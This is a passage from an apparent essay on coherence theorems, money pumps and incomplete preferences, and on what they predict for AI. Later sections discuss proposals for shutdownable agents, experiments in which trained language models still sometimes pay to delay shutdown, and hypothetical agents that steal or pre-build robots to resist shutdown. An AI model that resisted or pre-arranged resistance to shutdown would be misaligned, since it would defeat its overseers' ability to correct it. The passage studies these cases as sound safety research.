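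Suppose a coin toss will give the agent the ticket it likes less from one of these two choices. On heads it gets the 11 per cent chance of £1 million, and on tails the ticket with three possible results. It will then pay two pence to exchange that ticket for the one it likes more. Before the toss, its overall chances without the exchange are 5 per cent for £5 million, 50 per cent for £1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. The exchange costs two pence and leaves those chances the same. An agent that looks ahead can see this, so it will pay a penny before the toss to cancel the later offers, even though it could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

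An agent that obeys independence is safe from such losses. *Money pumping* gives a short proof. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that a draw will turn into A or B, and willingly swaps it for one that the same draw will turn into C or D. By independence, it must prefer C to A or D to B, since otherwise it would have no reason to swap. So after at least one result of the draw, it holds something better than it would have had. No trader can bring it back to its original position through further trades it welcomes, so no trader can be certain of gaining from it.

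### Keeping to a plan

An agent can escape all of these pumps by deciding at the start what to do and then doing it, even if its later preferences favour something else. Philosophers call this resolute choice. A resolute agent with circular preferences could avoid paying anything by planning to refuse all the trader's offers and then turning down the banana when it came, although it prefers bananas to apples. A resolute holder of the £5 million ticket could likewise avoid paying by turning down the certain million.

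Rabinowicz agreed that a trader cannot exploit such an agent, but he denied that rationality requires resoluteness. He suggested that acting rationally means choosing well at each point rather than over the whole series of choices.

Gustafsson goes further and argues that resolute choice does not defend the preferences themselves. He distinguishes six accounts of how it might work and rejects them all. On one account, the agent refuses the banana while still preferring it. He thinks this is irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. On another, the agent's preferences changed when it made the plan. But then it had to give up its cyclic preferences to be safe, which is what the pump was meant to show. He takes the same view of an experimental finding that people do not let themselves be pumped for long, since they seem to have learned that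 lesson.

An agent might be unable to depart from its plan because it has bound itself to it, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, but binding itself is a further option that the original problem did not include, and a trader could charge for it.

The agent might also want to be the sort of agent that keeps its plans, which some writers treat as a higher-order preference that overrides the others. Gustafsson replies that this belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, and that it would be a strange thing to want for its own sake. By the last trade, the agent can no longer keep the apple for free, and Gustafsson regards caring about that as honouring sunk costs. On the remaining and most modest account, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't stop the pump in which the agent pays first, though it does help agents with gaps in their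 preferences.

All of these replies concern what it is rational to do. The argument about AI needs a prediction of what a system will do, and some of the replies are less convincing for that purpose. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended a rule he calls self-regulation, which tells an agent to avoid, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list of available plans. When critics said that agents with circular preferences who follow this rule are irrational, he answered that such agents still avoid exploitation. Gustafsson dismisses this answer as irrelevant to whether circular preferences are rational, but it is directly relevant to whether a machine will lose money. Gustafsson also describes a more elaborate money pump, with trades that depend on chance events, that he thinks would exploit these agents too.

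The same goes for full resoluteness. If developers trained a system on its total result over many rounds of trading, the training could favour a policy of refusing the trader's offers throughout, whether or not a philosopher would call each refusal rational. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* observed that an agent with circular preferences can always protect itself by never completing a pump, or by never trading. Such a policy may leave the agent worse off, because it turns down things it wants. The commenter added that an agent that changes its preferences to fit the axioms also gives up things, or ways of caring about things, that it valued before. The axioms alone can't determine which loss is smaller, because that depends on how often the agent meets a pump and on what it would have to give up.

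### A penny to avoid any risk

Someone's preferences violate continuity if they prefer two chocolate bars to one, and one bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra bar.

Now suppose this person has two chocolate bars and a small risk of sudden death, and a trader offers to remove the risk for a penny. The person prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, and prefers one bar with no risk to two bars with any risk of death. By transitivity, the person prefers two bars less a penny to two bars with the risk, and so pays. The person would pay the penny whether the risk was 10 per cent or one in a trillion.

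The trader gets the penny for almost nothing, but the person has not suffered a sure loss, because in some very rare cases paying it saves a life. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and concludes that the exploitability premise is false or at least unsupported. Gustafsson also describes his argument for continuity as "almost" a money pump. To complete it, he needs the extra principle that a rational agent will not pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He allows that this principle is perhaps less plausible than a ban on sure losses.

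It isn't obvious that a capable system would drop this habit. A machine that gave absolute priority to preventing some catastrophe might willingly pay a small fixed sum to make it slightly less likely. But a swindler who promised to prevent the catastrophe for £100 would not find the machine easy to exploit, because it would consider the chance that the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could reduce the risk more if spent elsewhere.

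In a footnote, Gustafsson mentions a decision rule called stochastic leximin. Roughly, the agent first compares its options by the probability of the worst outcome, and considers less bad outcomes only to break ties. An agent that follows this rule has complete and transitive preferences and obeys independence, and no trader can lead it into a sure loss. But its preferences violate continuity, so no ordinary utility function represents its choices. This example refutes the general claim that every agent except an expected utility maximiser can be led into a sure loss.

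Violating only the continuity axiom is a small departure from expected utility, however. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that an agent that obeys the other three axioms can be represented by a ranked list of utility functions. The agent maximises the expected value of the first function and uses the next one only to break ties, so it would behave much like a maximiser with one overriding priority.

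### Six theorems

Writers on AI safety usually support the exploitability premise by citing theorems instead of working through money pumps. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines what each of the six most often cited theorems establishes.

| Result | What it takes for granted | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries with known probabilities | An agent is a maximiser exactly when its preferences satisfy the four axioms |
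| Savage | A different set of axioms, with no probabilities given | The agent is a maximiser, and its preferences reveal its probabilities |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms for preferences over propositions | The agent's choices fit expected utility |
| Dutch books | An agent that buys and sells bets at prices set by its beliefs | A bookmaker can inflict a sure loss exactly when those beliefs break the laws of probability |
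| Cox | Beliefs with numerical strengths that fit together in certain ways | The strengths can be converted into probabilities |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences in each possible circumstance | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities |

The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are all representation theorems, and none of them involves losses, trades or dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies only that an agent that breaks an axiom is not an expected utility maximiser. Showing that the agent will lose money requires a money-pump argument, which adds assumptions about how the agent chooses over time.

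Dutch books do involve sure losses, as an example in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility* shows. Suppose an agent thinks that 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if one candidate wins an election, and the same for a ticket on a rival. It thinks that 70 cents is fair for a ticket that pays $1 if either of them wins. A bookmaker buys the two separate tickets from the agent for 60 cents in total and sells it the joint ticket for 70. The agent loses 10 cents whatever the result. If either candidate wins, it receives $1 on the joint ticket and owes $1 on one of the tickets it sold. If neither wins, nobody owes anything.

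This agent's mistake is in its beliefs, since its probabilities for two mutually exclusive events do not add up correctly. A related argument shows that agents that update their beliefs incorrectly on new information can be led into a sure loss. Neither argument limits what an agent prefers, so an agent with consistent probabilities could still have cyclic preferences over fruit. Carlsmith has other worries about Dutch books. The agent might refuse to name prices, or foresee the series of bets and decline it. His main concern is that the set-up treats small sums of money as units of utility, which already assumes much of expected utility theory.

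Cox's theorem also concerns beliefs, but does not involve betting. It assumes that the strength of a belief is a number, and that the strength of "not B" depends only on the strength of B. It also assumes that the strength of "B and C" depends only on how strongly someone believes B and how strongly they would believe C if B were true. Under some further conditions, it follows that these numbers can be rescaled into probabilities. Carlsmith notes that several published statements of the theorem, including the original, have mathematical problems, though an additional principle may fix them.

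The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument about AI requires, because it links expected utility directly to domination. Suppose a doctor does not know which of two diseases a patient has. Treatment X scores 4 for either disease. Treatment Y scores 10 for the first disease and 0 for the second, and treatment Z does the reverse. Always giving X is a dominated policy, because tossing a coin to choose between Y and Z gives an average score of 5 for either disease. Always giving X also fails to maximise expected utility, whatever probabilities the doctor assigns to the diseases. If the first disease has probability p, Y has an expected score of 10p and Z of 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. If X scored 6, it would no longer be dominated, and it would be the best choice for a doctor who thought the two diseases equally likely.

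The theorem assumes those scores. In the example, the doctor can already rank every result of treating each disease and say how much better one is than another, and the theorem adds only the probabilities. If the doctor preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X for a patient known to have the first disease, there would be no scores to use, and the theorem would not apply. So it gives no independent reason to expect complete or transitive preferences.

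### The dispute over the name

Thornley counts a result as a coherence theorem only if it proves that any agent not representable as a maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. None of the six does this, and he concludes that there are no coherence theorems. Money pumps come closer, but he points out that they are not theorems. They depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices, and these might be false.

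Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro proposed to derive the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. He makes two objections to the derivation. The first is that Omohundro ignored completeness, and so confused having no circular preferences with having transitive ones. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to carrots, but has no view about apples and carrots. Its preferences contain no circle, so the fruit trader could not lead it through a circle of trades. But they are not transitive, because transitivity would require it to prefer apples to carrots. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid circles and still lack the full ranking of options that a utility function requires.

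Thornley also objects that Omohundro ignored continuity. Omohundro presented his argument about choices under uncertainty as a simpler version of one that Green published in 1987. But Green assumed all of the axioms except independence, including continuity, and described the result as only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. A simplified version of Green's argument needs those assumed axioms too.

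Both criticisms seem right. Omohundro's example of driving round San Francisco Bay shows that circular preferences can make an agent waste resources, but it doesn't show that an agent without such preferences has a utility function.

Several readers replied that Thornley had won the argument by defining "coherence theorem" narrowly. One used the term for any result showing that an agent that follows certain principles must have a certain property. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind. The reader compared denying this to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because some voting systems fall outside the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Another reader preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which covers any result showing that an agent that avoids some self-defeating behaviour must have some kind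 of consistency.

Thornley was willing to give up the name, but replied that nobody has proved that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be a maximiser. There are theorems for weaker claims, such as that an agent that avoids Dutch books must have consistent probabilities, but he argued that these don't support the conclusion that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Thornley is right that this conclusion doesn't follow, though the critics have a fair complaint about his title, since readers could easily take it to mean that the theorems themselves are false.

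Critics also objected that hardly anyone had believed the exact claim in the first place. A very powerful machine could violate the axioms only in some trivial matter that never comes up. It would not strictly be a maximiser, but it would behave like one in every way that people cared about. Thornley replied that he was denying even the modest claim that every agent that is not a maximiser follows a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The agent that follows stochastic leximin is a counterexample to that claim, so he was right to deny it, although he had in mind agents with incomplete preferences.

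His reply does not remove the practical worry. If most easily exploited habits disappear as systems improve, a machine could come to resemble a maximiser without any theorem requiring it to. One reader suggested that maximisers may be a simple and natural subset of all possible agents, and that developers who try to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. That prediction about what training and design produce needs its own evidence.

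Thornley also argues that if completeness fails, meaning that the agent cannot compare some pairs of options, money pumps support none of the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. This is true of the axioms in full, but some of Gustafsson's pumps work without completeness. One exploits an agent whose strict preferences form a circle, such as one that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. Another exploits an agent that prefers a certain £1 million to a 10/11 chance of £5 million but reverses its preference when both become less likely. A trader can take a penny from either agent, as long as the agent looks ahead and does not hold itself to a plan. Gustafsson has to assume completeness to establish full transitivity and the stronger form of independence that the representation theorem needs, and to construct his near-pump for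 continuity.

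## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences avoid exploitation?

A trader can exploit an agent that cannot compare some of its options, but only if the agent chooses carelessly between them. Simple rules prevent this without making the agent act against any of its preferences. It is less clear whether an agent that follows such a rule still behaves differently from a maximiser, and one proposal for building AI agents that accept being shut down depends on the answer.

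### Gaps and indifference

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose someone prefers neither. If they were indifferent, any small improvement to one option would make them prefer it, just as one extra dollar would decide a choice between two equal sums of money. But adding a dollar to the egg may well still leave them with no preference. A lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to one option is called a preferential gap, and preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete.

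An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when offered two options. If it picks at random, it could be indifferent between them or have a gap in its preferences. To tell which, an observer has to make one option slightly better or worse and offer the choice again.

A simple agent with gaps might rate job contracts on pay and free time, and prefer one contract to another only if it scores higher on both. Consider four contracts, with the score for pay first:

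- A = (10, 2)
- A⁻ = (9, 1), slightly worse than A on both scores
- A⁺ = (11, 3), slightly better than A on both scores
- B = (3, 8)

The agent prefers A⁺ to A and A to A⁻. It has a preference gap between B and each of the others, because B offers less pay and more free time than any of them. No utility function represents these preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, A and A⁻ would both have the same utility as B, and therefore the same utility as each other, but the agent prefers A to A⁻.

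### Three rules for choosing

Suppose the agent holds A and a trader offers B for it. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers A⁻ for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has (9, 1) when it could have kept (10, 2). The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it.

An agent with circular preferences prefers to make each of the swaps that together ruin it. Here, the agent with gaps has no preference that makes it accept either offer, and refusing just one would prevent the loss. If it tossed a coin each time, it would accept both offers one time in four. That is still a serious weakness, because a trader who can keep making such offers will eventually exploit it.

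*Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives one rule that blocks the pump. It treats a missing preference as a preference for keeping what one has, so the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. The agent then behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. In the example, one member cares about pay and the other about free time, and the first blocks the swap of A for B. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options that contain no circles, although it may need more than two members. He also applies the idea to efficient financial markets, which nobody can pump for money. In general, no single utility function describes such a market, because its response to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth.

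The rule protects the agent from loss but can make it miss a gain. Suppose the trader offers B for A and would then offer A⁺ for B. The agent refuses B, so it is never offered A⁺, which is better than A in both respects. The agent has lost nothing, but it has followed a dominated strategy.

Under Thornley's rule, the agent remembers the options it has turned down and never chooses anything it considers strictly worse than one of them. An agent that has given up A for B can then take A⁺ but not A⁻, because A⁻ is worse than A.

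As worded, however, the rule only forbids certain choices, so the agent could still keep A at the start and miss A⁺. An agent that knows the offers in advance can avoid this by applying the same test to whole plans. Keeping A would mean turning down a plan that ends with A⁺, which it prefers to A, so it has to make the first swap. After that it may stop at B or go on to A⁺, because its preferences have a gap between the two.

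| Rule | Where the agent may end if A⁻ is the last offer | Where it may end if A⁺ is the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | A, B or A⁻ | A, B or A⁺ |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | A | A |
| Never take anything worse than an option turned down | A or B | A, B or A⁺ |
| The same test, applied to whole plans | A or B | B or A⁺ |

Thornley also proves that his rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can work backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent gives up A, and the rule later forces it to reject Y and take Z, although it prefers Y to Z. The rule can only have excluded Y because Y is worse than A. By transitivity, Z is also worse than A. So everything the agent could reach by giving up A was worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would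 have kept A.

This makes the rule easier to defend than resolute choice, which would protect an agent with circular preferences from exploitation by requiring it to refuse a banana it wants. An agent with gaps that refuses A⁻ gives up nothing it prefers to B.

In 2023 the philosopher Sami Petersen proved a more general result about choosing among whole plans. Roughly, his agent rules out every plan that is strictly worse than another plan available at the outset, picks arbitrarily among the rest, and never later switches to a plan it has ruled out. The result assumes that a decision tree with probabilities for chance events correctly represents the agent's situation, that the agent applies the rule to the whole tree, and that the gaps in its preferences could be filled in without contradiction. Under these conditions, no other sequence of actions would predictably have left the agent better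 off by its own preferences, however large the tree.

Real agents often have mistaken beliefs about the future. Petersen replies that an agent with complete preferences would also make mistakes in the same kinds of situation, so the mistakes come from the agent's beliefs rather than from gaps in its preferences. This seems right, so the exploitability premise fails for completeness, at least for agents that can plan ahead and remember what they have turned down.

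### Would the agent's parts strike a bargain?

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about his rule, because Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that a committee of capable members would not keep passing up gains. Suppose Alice and Bob form a small market in which each can veto any trade. Alice blocks a trade in which she would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Bob blocks another in which Alice would gain three peppers and he would lose two mushrooms. If they accepted both trades and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off. Soares expects capable agents to find arrangements like this because they want the gains they would otherwise miss.

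In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell turn this into a general argument. John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, they can get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

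Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. This might be unfair to David if chances for the second swap came up more often, so the contract uses random numbers to decide whether a veto is lifted. Suppose that lifting John's veto would turn 10 per cent of their pizzas from mushroom to anchovy, and lifting David's would turn 20 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one half, the expected share of anchovy stays the same. On average, 10 per cent of pizzas change from mushroom to pepperoni, which suits them both.

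The contract fills in the missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same approach works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has a gap between each and some third option. The job-seeking agent fits this pattern, since it prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between each and B. They conclude that such a system has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, and will keep doing so until it maximises a utility function.

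Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and describe several of its weaknesses. One is that John and David think only about the present when they trade but about the future when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell answer that this combination is realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both would accept, although bets or insurance could perhaps make up the difference. Bargaining can also break down.

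Thornley replied with small decision trees in which an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids every dominated strategy without filling them in. Petersen pointed out that Wentworth and Lorell's argument tacitly assumes a system that considers only the next step and keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers the alternative. Such a system has a reason to change, but it could adopt a better rule for choosing without changing its preferences. Petersen also asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, as opposed to its negotiating parts, would strictly prefer to following his rule, though his result implies that none exists.

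Wentworth suspected that the small trees worked only because they left out most of the trades a real agent might meet. Petersen answered that his theorem puts no limit on the size of the tree. This answer settles whether the agent can avoid dominated plans, but Wentworth also wanted to know whether an agent that avoids them all would still show any gaps in its behaviour.

### When gaps disappear from behaviour

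An agent that has swapped A for B and then refuses to swap B for A⁻ looks as if it prefers B to A⁻. But it might have accepted A⁻ if it had never held A. Its choices depend on its history, so no single ranking of the four contracts predicts them all.

Chance events restrict the agent much further. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two choices the job-seeker will face. On heads it chooses between A = (10, 2) and B = (3, 8). On tails it chooses between C = (6, 1) and D = (2, 9). It has a gap in each pair. Suppose also that it prefers one plan to another if the first has higher average scores for both pay and free time. Its four possible plans have these averages:

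| Plan | Average pay | Average free time |
|---|---|---|
| A on heads, C on tails | 8 | 1.5 |
| A on heads, D on tails | 6 | 5.5 |
| B on heads, C on tails | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B on heads, D on tails | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Taking B on heads and C on tails gives less pay and less free time on average than taking A on heads and D on tails. By choosing B over A, the agent gives up 7 points of pay for 6 of free time, and by choosing C over D, it gives up 8 points of free time for 4 of pay. To avoid this waste, an agent that intends to take B on heads has to take D on tails, although it has no preference between C and D.

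As the agent faces more such choices, the only plans left are those of an agent with a fixed exchange rate between pay and free time. If it can also randomise between plans, any plan that no other beats on both average pay and average free time maximises some weighted sum of the two, a result similar to the complete class theorem. So a job-seeker that faces many gambles and avoids every dominated plan behaves like a maximiser. Its preferences don't determine the weights, though, so two identical agents could settle on different ones. Wentworth and Lorell were right about how such an agent would come to behave, even though it never has to change its preferences.

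Petersen calls this narrowing trammelling, and his results put limits on it. He gives the example of an agent whose options fall into separate classes. The agent can rank options within a class but can never compare options from different classes. It can discard all but the best option in each class, but its choice among those remains arbitrary.

### An agent with no preference about when it is shut down

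Petersen's illustration is close to a practical proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), which is to train agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. The aim is to keep AI systems from disabling their off switches the way Omohundro's chess robot does.

Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run's length is the time until shutdown. He calls this condition POST ("Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories"). He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Indifference between a short run and a long one would not be enough, because an indifferent agent would prefer the long run as soon as it offered one extra paperclip, and would then have a reason to resist shutdown. An agent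 with a preferential gap between the two runs would still lack a preference after the paperclip was added.

An agent that also chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be alarming. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Allowing shutdown might give it a 99 per cent chance of a short run and a 1 per cent chance of a long one, while resisting might reverse those odds. The agent is therefore choosing between two lotteries over the same run lengths, and it can prefer one lottery to the other.

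Thornley imagines an ice-cream shop where the spin of a wheel determines a customer's flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not pay the server a dollar to make one of them more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths should not give anything up to make a longer run more likely. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality, and proves that it follows from POST together with conditions he expects competent agents to meet.

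His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, the effort costs it the first paperclip, but its chance of making the other two rises to 90 per cent. The expected totals are

Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

A maximiser of expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none in a short run, and three instead of two in a long run. Since allowing shutdown is better in both cases, the agent does so.

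This argument works only if resisting shutdown sets back the agent's goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resisting uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could have spent on that goal. He allows for exceptions. An agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, or it might treat surviving an act of resistance as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. He suggests providing several ways to shut an agent down and ensuring that resistance would set back its goal.

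A neutral agent can still plan for the long term. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule. If u₁, u₂ and so on are an option's expected utilities given each possible length, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of those lengths, then

a maximiser ranks options by p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …,

a neutral agent ranks them by u₁ + u₂ + ….

Suppose an agent can earn either $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. It adds what each option earns if it is shut down early to what the option earns if it keeps running. The totals are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it chooses the second option. Developers can also rescale the utilities for each length of operation so that the agent acts as if some lengths were more likely than others. It behaves like a maximiser that is sure it can't affect when it is shut down, but it doesn't have to believe anything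 false.

The stronger rule gives the agent complete preferences over every choice it will face in deployment. As Thornley points out, the gaps appear only between runs of different lengths, which the agent chooses between in training. These gaps still affect its behaviour later, because they make it ignore the probabilities of different lengths. The agent is not an ordinary utility maximiser, because its preferences violate the independence axiom.

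### Training experiments

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) first tested the idea on simple agents that moved around small grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and language models. In the grids, an agent collects coins until it is shut down, and it can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The agent repeats the same situation many times. Each time it chooses a particular run length, the reward for choosing that length again falls, so the best policy is to vary the length and collect as many coins as possible in each run.

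The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split between two. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. In new grids, networks trained in the ordinary way scored 0 for neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Networks trained with the new reward scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that varied behaviour in training prevents overfitting.

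A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo and can either accept the default shutdown time, for a score of 7 or 6, or ask for more time, for a score of 10 or 8. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the best short option and the best long one, and almost never chose the worse option of either length.

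The harder test used gambles, which had not appeared in training. In one example, a speech would score 4 if the model was shut down early and 9 if it was shut down late, and the chance of early shutdown was 60 per cent. The model could halve that chance with some effort, but the speech would then score only 3 or 8. A neutral agent would not make this effort, because it lowers the score for each shutdown time, even though it raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5.

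| Model | Chance of choosing a longer run | Chance of paying to delay shutdown | Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 99.5% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 49% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 79% | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 50% | 23% | 0% |

Training changed the models' behaviour in a kind of choice they had not practised, but they remained well short of neutral. A neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and the trained models still gave that option a probability of 23 to 30 per cent. Control prompts suggest that Qwen had learned roughly what was intended. It tended to influence shutdown when this improved the score at each length, and was close to indifferent when doing so left the score unchanged. Llama had learned something cruder, becoming reluctant to influence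 shutdown even when this improved its scores. The tests offered written, labelled options, so they don't show what a trained agent would do during a long task with real tools.

### Costs and objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this training makes agents much less useful. In the grids, delaying shutdown often lets an agent collect more coins, yet a neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run contains. There is therefore no limit to what the agent may lose. The researchers' usefulness score misses this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid their taxes, but ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

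Thornley would answer the coin example by saying that real choices are between lotteries, and that a neutral agent can make long-term investments when choosing between lotteries. But one of his examples shows that such an agent can still lose out. An agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99 per cent chance of running long enough to earn another $100, and if it steals, that chance is 1 per cent. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. A neutral agent steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether the run is short or long.

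Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about avoiding theft. Developers would have to correct each kind of recklessness as they discovered it. This is reasonable if the agent's mistakes are small and visible, but much less so if a single mistake could be disastrous.

Neutral agents can also have a reason to arrange resistance to shutdown in advance. Suppose an agent has earned $2 before a third step, and a coin toss decides whether that step will bring $0 or $3. If it will bring $3, people will probably shut the agent down first. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot to resist shutdown in that case. Runs that end before the third step would still earn $2, but the average for longer runs would rise from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of them would include the $3. A neutral agent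 will therefore build the robot if it is cheap enough, though it would pay nothing to resist after the toss. This resembles Gustafsson's pump for independence, in which an agent pays beforehand to control its own later choice. Thornley expects few problems in practice, because such arrangements use up resources and work only if the agent can bind itself or a helper in advance.

A neutral agent might also create agents that are not neutral, and Thornley concedes that this is hard to rule out. He points out that the easiest way to make a capable helper is to copy oneself, and that a copy would also be neutral. He also expects that a neutral agent would not go to extra trouble to hide what it was doing, so people could notice it more easily.

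Thorstad questions whether developers need such a safeguard at all. The theorems that motivate it describe an agent that cares about shutdown only because of what happens afterwards. But an urgent request to stop also gives an agent reason to think that continuing would turn out badly, and an agent that cares at all about what people want has a further reason to comply. Thornley designed his proposal for cases where training has failed to make the agent care about what people want, so the disagreement is partly about how likely that failure is.

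Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would give up the continuity axiom to solve the shutdown problem. Their agent gives an instruction to shut down absolute priority over its task, so no benefit from the task, however large, can justify evading the instruction. They also consider incomplete preferences in the people who train the agent. Developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick differently on another day, and then looks irrational to the system learning from those choices. In their model, a system has less reason to defer to a person who looks irrational to it.

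## If any behaviour can be described as maximising utility, what does the argument predict?

An observer who describes outcomes in enough detail can make any behaviour fit all four axioms, even though the disputes over the axioms assume that an observer can tell when an agent has broken one. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to object to the argument about AI. If every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, then we can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it is a maximiser. We also have to assume something about which utility function it maximises, and any prediction comes mostly from that assumption.

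### Utility functions for twitching and for going in circles

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. A random number generator drives its motors, and it predicts nothing. Let h be a complete history of the world, including everything the robot does, and define

u(h) = 1 if every movement in h is the one the robot's machinery would produce at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The robot is certain to score 1 by twitching as it does, and any other movement would score 0, so it maximises u perfectly. If it breaks down tomorrow, the history that includes the breakdown still scores 1, so maximising u gives it no reason to prevent the breakdown. A robot that maximised its number of twitches, by contrast, would have reason to protect its power supply.

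Shah's own version awards a point for each step at which the agent follows its rule, which works for an agent that never stops. But suppose a robot that always follows its rule is switched off after two steps, with 2 points. If breaking the rule at the second step would let it run for three more steps, following the rule each time, it would earn 4 points, so always following the rule would not maximise its score. Scoring the whole history at once avoids this problem.

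Bales gives the fruit trader's victim the same treatment, using utilities that depend on the time. Suppose a penny is worth one unit of utility, and the agent values the fruit it holds after each offer as follows:

| Fruit held | After the first offer | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Banana | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the agent makes all three trades, it gains 2 each time and pays three pence, for a total of 3. If it keeps its apple, it gets only 2. Trading leaves it with the same apple and three pence less, but better off by its own standards. These preferences are odd, but people also pay to end up where they started when they buy a return ticket. AI Impacts accepts the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent might rate that history above all others.

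The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still useful, and Shah sees it as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and transitivity reduces the 45 choices to one ranked list. There are infinitely many lotteries over the ten outcomes, but by the theorem ten utilities are enough to settle every choice between them. The theorem doesn't limit which outcomes get high utilities, though, and the danger depends on which ones do.

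He also imagines a world without chance, where the machine can foresee everything. If the argument about AI is sound, it should work there too. But in such a world the axioms about lotteries have nothing to apply to, which leaves little more than transitivity, and nobody could infer from transitive preferences alone that a machine will take over.

Shah wasn't arguing that advanced AI will be safe. He thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but this is a prediction about what people will do, and theorems about rational choice don't support it. He also points out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives assumes goals by defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has them.

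### Fine descriptions also remove the sure loss

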